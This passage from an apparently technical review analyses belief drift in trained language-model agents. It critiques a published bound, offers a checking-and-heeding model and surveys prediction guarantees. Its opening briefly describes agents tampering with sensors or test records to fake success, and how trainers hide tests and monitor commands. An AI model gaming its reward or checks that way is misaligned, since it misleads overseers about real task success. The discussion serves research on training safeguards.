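| Fixed payment with audits (Chan) | Influencing the outcome | Theorem |
| Indifference methods | Causing or preventing the event | Theorems and a worked example |

All of these remedies assume the recorded outcome is the real one. An agent that can alter the sensor or the record can make a false claim look true without changing the fact. A better scoring rule won't prevent this, so the trainer has to keep the record out of the agent's reach. Ge and colleagues calculate the task reward from hidden tests in a fresh copy of the software environment, which the agent can't access. During training, they also monitored every command that touched a test file or started a test. They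 report that none of the 2,442 such commands they detected was an attempt to cheat.

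## What such training can guarantee about belief drift

Tang and colleagues claim that ReBel raises the success rate, and they argue in an appendix that its consistency reward keeps an agent's beliefs within a fixed distance of the facts, however long the agent acts. The proof has gaps, which show what a sound guarantee would have to include. Some older theorems are much firmer, but most of them limit errors in an agent's predictions rather than in its beliefs about what it can't see.

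### Movement is not drift

Tang and colleagues write their definition of drift, the distance between belief and fact, as

$$d_t = D\bigl(b_t,\ \phi(s_t)\bigr)$$

where s is the hidden state, φ picks out the facts that matter for the task, b is the agent's belief and D is a measure of distance. By this definition, an agent that starts with a false belief has drifted before it does anything. It is clearer to call d the belief error and to keep the word "drift" for growth in that error.

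An agent's belief can change a lot even when the agent makes no mistakes. Suppose the key is in box 4 and the agent opens boxes 2, 1 and 3 in that order.

| Probability the agent should give | At the start | Box 2 is empty | Box 1 is empty | Box 3 is empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The key is in box 3 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| The key is in box 4 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |

The agent follows Bayes' rule exactly, yet the probability it assigns to the false claim about box 3 doubles before dropping to zero. Someone who tracked only that claim through the first two openings would think the agent was drifting.

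Over many cases such detours average out. A correct probability equals the average of the correct probabilities that may follow it, which temporal-difference learning also relies on. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021) uses this to relate movement, the sum of the squared changes in a probability p, to uncertainty, defined as p(1 − p). If somebody starts with the right probability and updates by Bayes' rule, their expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty.

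In the box example, the claim that the key is in box 4 has an initial uncertainty of 1/4 × 3/4, or 0.19. If the agent opens boxes until it finds the key, the squared changes in its probability for this claim add up to 0.06 if the key is in box 2, 0.12 if it is in box 1, and 0.28 if it is in box 3 or 4. The average over the four cases is 0.19, equal to the initial uncertainty.

The quantity p(1 − p) is also the average squared error of an honest forecaster. For a fact that doesn't change, a correct Bayesian's squared error therefore never grows on average, although it can grow in a single episode. This gives a test for drift. If the error, averaged over many episodes, rises from step to step, the agent is misreading its evidence or started from bad probabilities, or the facts are changing.

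Movement can also reveal bad updating when nobody knows the facts. A Bayesian who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25, so there is at most a 5% chance that the movement exceeds 5. In the 2019 version of their paper, Augenblick and Rabin applied a sharper version of this test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, which is what overreaction to news would produce. But an agent that is certain the key is in box 2 and never changes its mind has no movement and no uncertainty, so it passes the test even if the key is in another box.

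### ReBel's bound

For a list of predicates, Tang and colleagues measure the belief error as a weighted sum of the errors on each one. Let κ be the share of predicates that the next observation can check. With angle brackets for averages, their Proposition 1 says that there are positive constants α, c₁ and c₂ for which

$$\langle d_{t+1}\rangle \le (1-\alpha\kappa_t)\,\langle d_t\rangle + c_1\,\bigl(1-\langle r_t^{\text{cons}}\rangle\bigr) + c_2(\rho+\Delta_{\text{err}})$$

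The first term is the error the agent carries over from the current step. If α is 0.4 and the next observation can check half of the predicates, the agent keeps 80% of its error. The second term adds error when the consistency reward is below 1. The third term covers claims waiting in the pending buffer. In this term, ρ is the chance that a claim waits longer than a maximum delay, and Δ_err is the most error that can build up during the wait.

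If κ never falls below κ̄ and the consistency reward falls short of 1 by at most ε_cons on average, applying the inequality again and again gives a long-run limit:

$$\limsup_{t\to\infty}\,\langle d_t\rangle \le \frac{c_1\,\varepsilon_{\text{cons}}+c_2(\rho+\Delta_{\text{err}})}{\alpha\,\bar\kappa}$$

The numerator is the error added at each step, and the denominator is how quickly checking removes it. Tang and colleagues give no values for the constants, so the size of the limit is unknown. If α is 0.5, c₁ and c₂ are 1, κ̄ is 0.4, and ε_cons and ρ + Δ_err are each 0.05, the limit is 0.5, which would allow half of an agent's equally weighted beliefs to be wrong. If κ̄ is 0.2 instead, the limit is 1, which would allow all of them to be wrong.

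### Why the bound does not follow

The bound depends on the first term, which shrinks the old error at every step. Tang and colleagues argue that a higher consistency reward means less error among the beliefs that an observation can check, and that waiting adds at most Δ_err. They conclude that these two effects together give the bound. But neither effect connects the agent's next belief to its current one, so they have in effect assumed the shrinking that they set out to prove. Their premises don't even require an agent to change its mind when it sees an empty box.

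Even for agents that use Bayes' rule, it would be risky to assume that similar beliefs stay similar. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, point out that a Bayesian update can push two beliefs further apart. Suppose one agent gives boxes 2, 3 and 4 probabilities of 98%, 1.5% and 0.5%, and another gives them 98%, 0.5% and 1.5%. If box 2 turns out to be empty, the first agent should give box 3 a probability of 75%, and the second should give it 25%.

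A small example shows that Proposition 1 is false as stated. Suppose an agent has two equally weighted beliefs. It correctly believes that it is carrying nothing, and every observation confirms this. It also wrongly believes that the key is in box 3, and no observation can check this for five steps. The error stays at 0.5 during those steps because half of the agent's beliefs are wrong.

The next observation can check one of the two beliefs, so κ in the bound is 1/2. The only checked belief is right, so the consistency reward is 1 and the second term is zero. A later observation checks the claim about the key within the maximum delay, so ρ is zero. The agent's error doesn't grow during the wait, so Δ_err is also zero. With α at 0.5, the bound allows the following errors.

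| Steps taken | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest error the bound allows | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Actual error | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Changing the constants doesn't save the proposition, because any positive α makes the bound fall, and c₁ and c₂ both multiply zero. The proposition would hold if Δ_err were read as all the error that remains during the wait, including the error present at the start, but the bound would then rule nothing out, because a large enough c₂ covers any error.

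The proposition should also require that observations check wrong beliefs as often as right ones. Checking half of an agent's beliefs removes half of its error only if the checked half contains half of the mistakes. This can easily fail because the agent's beliefs affect where it looks, and the mistakes that last longest are likely to be those that keep it away from the evidence against them. For example, an agent that wrongly believes the key is in box 3 will go there and find out, but one that wrongly believes box 3 is empty will stay away.

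The bound also omits verifier error, even though the premises allow a belief that passes its check to be off by as much as δ_obs. If every observation checks and confirms every belief, the bound falls to zero, but under the premises each belief can stay off by δ_obs forever. Adding a term for verifier error would easily fix this.

A harder problem is that the proof confuses steps within an episode with training updates between episodes. The limit concerns infinitely many steps, but an ALFWorld episode has at most 30, and ReBel's episodes averaged about nine by the end of training. If the error shrank by 10% per step, 39% of the initial error would remain after nine steps. The consistency reward also can't correct a belief during an episode, because ReBel updates the model's weights only between episodes. During an episode, the agent can correct a belief only by interpreting its observations.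 The reward can make the agent better at this in later episodes, so a sound bound would need a term for how the agent responds to evidence.

### A model of checking and heeding

The model below is a new illustration, not a published result, and it is much simpler than any real agent. The agent holds many true-or-false beliefs. At each step, three things can happen to a belief:

1. If it is right, it goes stale with probability m, because the fact has changed.
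2. With probability k, an observation checks it and the agent heeds the result.
3. After a check that the agent heeds, the belief is wrong with probability e, for example because the verifier misread the observation.

A wrong belief never becomes right by chance, and k is the same for right and wrong beliefs, which supplies the condition missing from ReBel's proof. If x is the share of beliefs that are wrong, then

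$$x_{t+1} = (1-k)\bigl[x_t+m(1-x_t)\bigr]+ke$$

The distance between x and its long-run value shrinks by a factor of (1 − k)(1 − m) at each step, so the contraction now follows from stated assumptions about the agent and its world. The long-run value is

$$x^* = \frac{(1-k)\,m+k\,e}{1-(1-k)(1-m)}$$

Here are some values when facts change with probability 0.02 per step.

| Chance that a belief is checked and heeded (k) | Chance that a check errs (e) | Long-run share of wrong beliefs |
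|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 12% |
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 31% |
| 0.20 | 0 | 7% |
| 0.20 | 0, but results arrive ten steps old | 24% |

In the last row, the verifier makes no mistakes, but its results arrive ten steps late. A result that was right ten steps ago has an 18% chance of being out of date, and this probability replaces e. The delay does more than three times as much harm here as a verifier error rate of one in twenty checks.

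These levels matter even in short episodes. With k at 0.05, an agent that starts with only true beliefs will be wrong about 28% of them after 30 steps. If nothing in the world changes, m is 0 and the long-run share is e, however rare the checks are. The checking rate then determines only how long the agent stays wrong. If the checks are reliable, an initially wrong belief has a 21% chance of lasting 30 steps when k is 0.05, and almost none when k is 0.2.

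In the model, a belief gets corrected only if an observation bears on it and the agent heeds that observation, so k is the product of these two probabilities. Training can change only the second. Suppose observations bear on a given belief one step in five. If an agent heeds only one in four of these observations, k is 0.05 and 31% of its beliefs will be wrong. If training teaches it to heed all of them, k rises to 0.2 and the share falls to 12%. Any further improvement has to come from more or better observations.

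Training with RLVB taught agents to keep looking, and they succeeded more often because of it. But no reward can help an agent observe a fact that none of its actions would reveal. If such facts change at the same rate as the others, an agent that starts out right about all of them will be wrong about 45% of them after 30 steps.

Drift is much worse when the agent checks wrong beliefs less often than right ones. Suppose it checks and heeds evidence about right beliefs with probability 0.2 and about wrong ones with probability 0.05, while the other values stay as in the first row of the table. The long-run share of wrong beliefs is then 38%. A trainer who knew only the average checking rate, 14%, would use the formula and expect 15%. The consistency reward would give little sign of the problem, because only about one in seven of the beliefs the agent checks would be wrong.

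### Firmer guarantees, about predictions

For predictions of what an agent will observe, mathematicians have proved guarantees that don't need a mixing rate or a made-up constant. One of the strongest applies to an agent that gives a prior weight to each of many hypotheses about how its observations arise. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* (Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2007) explains that the agent predicts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, so if the true hypothesis has prior weight w, the agent gives any series of observations at least w times its true probability. Taking logarithms shows that the agent's total logarithmic score can never fall more than ln(1/w) behind that of somebody who knew the true hypothesis from the start.

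If w is 1/1000, the agent loses at most 6.9 over its whole life. Its expected total squared error, summed over all possible outcomes and all time, is also at most 6.9. When an observation has two possible outcomes, being off by ten percentage points adds 0.02 to this total. The agent should therefore expect to be off by that much at most about 345 times, even if it makes billions of predictions.

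The bound limits the total error but not when errors occur, so a mistake may come after a million good predictions. It holds only if the true hypothesis is among those the agent considers. Solomonoff's universal predictor meets this condition for every world that a program can simulate, including worlds with random events, by giving some weight to every computable hypothesis. But Chernov and colleagues note that nobody can compute it exactly, and that its universality rules out useful statements about its accuracy at any particular time.

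The guarantee is weaker when the agent can predict only part of what it sees. *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (Bauwens and Kuznetsov, 2026) considers sequences such as 00 11 00 00 11, where every second digit repeats the one before it and the rest may follow no rule. Earlier work had shown that the universal predictor's error on the predictable digits tends to zero. Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove that for some patterns these errors can still add up to infinity, although their squares have a finite sum. Errors of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on behave this way.

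In 1962, Blackwell and Dubins published a theorem about forecasts of the whole future, not only the next observation. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) states it, the agent's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, with probability 1, if the truth is "absolutely continuous" with respect to the agent's beliefs, meaning that any event to which the agent assigns zero probability really has zero probability.

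An agent can fail this condition even if it gives every finite series of observations a positive probability. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is fair, but the coin lands heads 60% of the time. The agent considers every finite series of tosses possible, but it gives zero probability to a long-run frequency of 60% heads, which is bound to happen, and it will go on forecasting 50% forever. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) shows that the condition is essentially necessary, so the theorem can't be made much more general. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes.

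A forecaster who randomizes can guarantee long-run calibration without assuming anything about the world. *Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) shows this by treating forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the events. Without randomizing, the forecaster may not be calibrated, since it might rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and stay dry whenever it is not.

A forecaster can therefore guarantee calibration without knowing anything about the events. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster there who says 50% every day is as well calibrated as one who alternates between 100% and 0% and is always right.

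Some claims are settled by proof instead of observation, such as whether a program will ever print a certain number. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant et al., 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such claims. It treats the probabilities as market prices and sets them so that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. The probabilities of provable claims approach 1, and those of refutable claims approach 0. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and this guarantee doesn't cover claims that can be neither proved nor refuted.

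None of these theorems applies directly to a trained language model, which doesn't average over an explicit list of hypotheses and has no known prior weight on the truth. The theorems show what an ideal learner could achieve, and even that learner can keep a false belief.

### A box that nobody opens

Suppose there is a fifth box, permanently locked, with a coin inside. The agent assigns a 99% probability to the box being empty. Nothing else in the room depends on what the box contains, so every observation is equally likely whether the box is empty or holds a coin. If the agent updates by Bayes' rule, its probability therefore stays at 99%, however many steps it takes.

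This false belief about the box doesn't cause any bad predictions, and all the guarantees still hold. The total prediction error stays below ln(1/w), the agent's forecasts merge with the true ones, and its forecasts of observations can be perfectly calibrated. The agent's predictions would reveal the hidden state only if different hidden states led to different observations.

The same problem can arise when the box is unlocked. If the agent never looks inside because it expects to find nothing, its observations will be the same as before. It also falsely predicts that it would see an empty box if it looked. The consistency reward can't penalize this prediction, because the buffer never receives an observation that tests it. The mug episode showed the opposite combination, since the agent's beliefs about the mug were true but its predictions about the groceries were poor.

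Making the agent look at random would break the deadlock but use up some of its steps. If it opens the box with a probability of 1% at each step, it will take 100 steps on average to discover the coin. That is too slow in a changing world. In the model above, with m at 0.02 and e at 0.05, checking at this rate still leaves 68% of such beliefs wrong in the long run. Checking the box in a copy of the simulator, as described earlier, would use none of the agent's steps.

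### Limits on wrong beliefs and wrong choices

Zolnouri and Cayci do bound errors in beliefs about a hidden state. Their agent applies Bayes' rule, but with a learned model of the world that is slightly wrong, so every update adds a little error. They measure the total variation distance between the agent's belief and the exact posterior. This is half the sum of the differences between the two sets of probabilities, so it is at most 1. Its expected value satisfies

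$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance at step } t] \le c\;\frac{1-\lambda^t}{1-\lambda}, \qquad \lambda=(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$$

provided that λ is below 1. The number c grows with the errors in the learned model. The other two numbers measure overlap. To find κ_P, take two hidden states and the same action, and add up, over all possible next states, the smaller of the two probabilities of reaching it. The lowest such total for any pair of states and any action is κ_P. (Strictly, it is the lowest over all the models under consideration.) κ_Φ is the same measure for observations.

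If κ_P is 0.8 and κ_Φ is 0.5, λ is 0.5. With an error of c = 0.02 per step, the expected distance then never exceeds 0.04. Unlike Tang and colleagues, Zolnouri and Cayci derive their contraction from a condition on the world.

They also bound the average distance over a single run. With the same numbers, there is a 95% chance that the average over 1,000 steps is below about 0.14. For a run of 30 steps, the length of the longest ALFWorld episodes, the same formula gives a bound of 1.00, which is uninformative because no distance can be larger than 1.

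The condition also excludes the four boxes. The key never moves, so two different states never lead to the same next state. That makes κ_P zero, and λ can't be below 1 whatever the agent observes. The theorem works for worlds that mix, where the key is likely to end up in the same places wherever it was before, so old mistakes about its position stop mattering. Mistakes can last when objects stay put, as mugs might in a kitchen.

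Mixing can also keep an agent's beliefs far from the facts. Suppose somebody puts the key in one of four boxes at random at every step, and the agent's observations give no information about which one. The exact posterior is always 1/4 for each box, and an agent can match it perfectly, but its distance from the facts is always 0.75. A small error relative to the posterior means that the agent uses its evidence well, but its beliefs can still be far from the facts if that evidence is poor.

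For many purposes, the agent's choices matter more than its beliefs. Ge and colleagues have a result about this for agents that choose among several commands by forecasting the result of each. Let δ be the divergence between the true probabilities of a command's results and the forecast ones, and let U be the largest payoff. If k* is the best command and k̂ is the one that looks best to the agent, the expected loss from choosing k̂ is at most

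$$U\left(\sqrt{\delta_{k^*}/2}+\sqrt{\delta_{\hat k}/2}\right)$$

Suppose a passing test is worth 1. The test passes 70% of the time after command A, and the agent forecasts this correctly. It passes 50% of the time after command B, but the agent forecasts 75% and so runs B. The agent loses 0.20 on average compared with running A, and the bound on this loss is 0.27.

This bound is sound and relevant to trainers. But δ is hard to keep small for the best command, because ANTE's prediction loss corrects forecasts only for commands that the agent runs. If the agent forecasts a 10% chance of passing for a command that passes 90% of the time, the bound allows a loss of at least 0.94.

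### After the reward stops

After training, ReBel no longer uses its consistency reward or pending buffer, and the model's weights stay fixed. The agent still writes a belief at each step and reads it at the next. If training has taught it to abandon a belief about a box's contents when it sees that the box is empty, it can keep doing so without the reward. The agent can therefore still correct its beliefs within an episode, but with fixed weights it is no longer corrected between episodes.

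How well the agent does then depends on whether its new surroundings resemble the old ones. In the model of checking and heeding, if an agent with k at 0.2 and e at 0.05 moves from a world where facts change 2% of the time to one where they change 10% of the time, and keeps the same habits, the share of its beliefs that are wrong rises from 12% to 32%. Calibration can fail in a similar way. If claims of some kind came true 70% of the time in training and now come true 40% of the time, an agent that still says 70% adds an average of 0.09 to its Brier loss per claim. The agent can correct this only if it notices the change from what it has read in the current episode.

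Ge and colleagues report that their agent's ability to anticipate results carries over to unfamiliar tasks and to other harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. The agent's higher success rates on benchmarks outside its training are only indirect evidence of this, since agents can succeed more often without anticipating their results better.

ANTE's forecasts also remain useful after training, because the agent can use them to choose between commands. For the smallest model, choosing this way used about 31% more tokens than a single attempt. Every command that runs a check still produces a result, so the operator can keep comparing forecasts with results even though no reward depends on them. A drop in forecast accuracy would suggest that the agent's surroundings have changed, and the operator could then resume training on the new mismatches. Steady accuracy is less informative,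 since the agent may be running only checks whose results are easy to predict.
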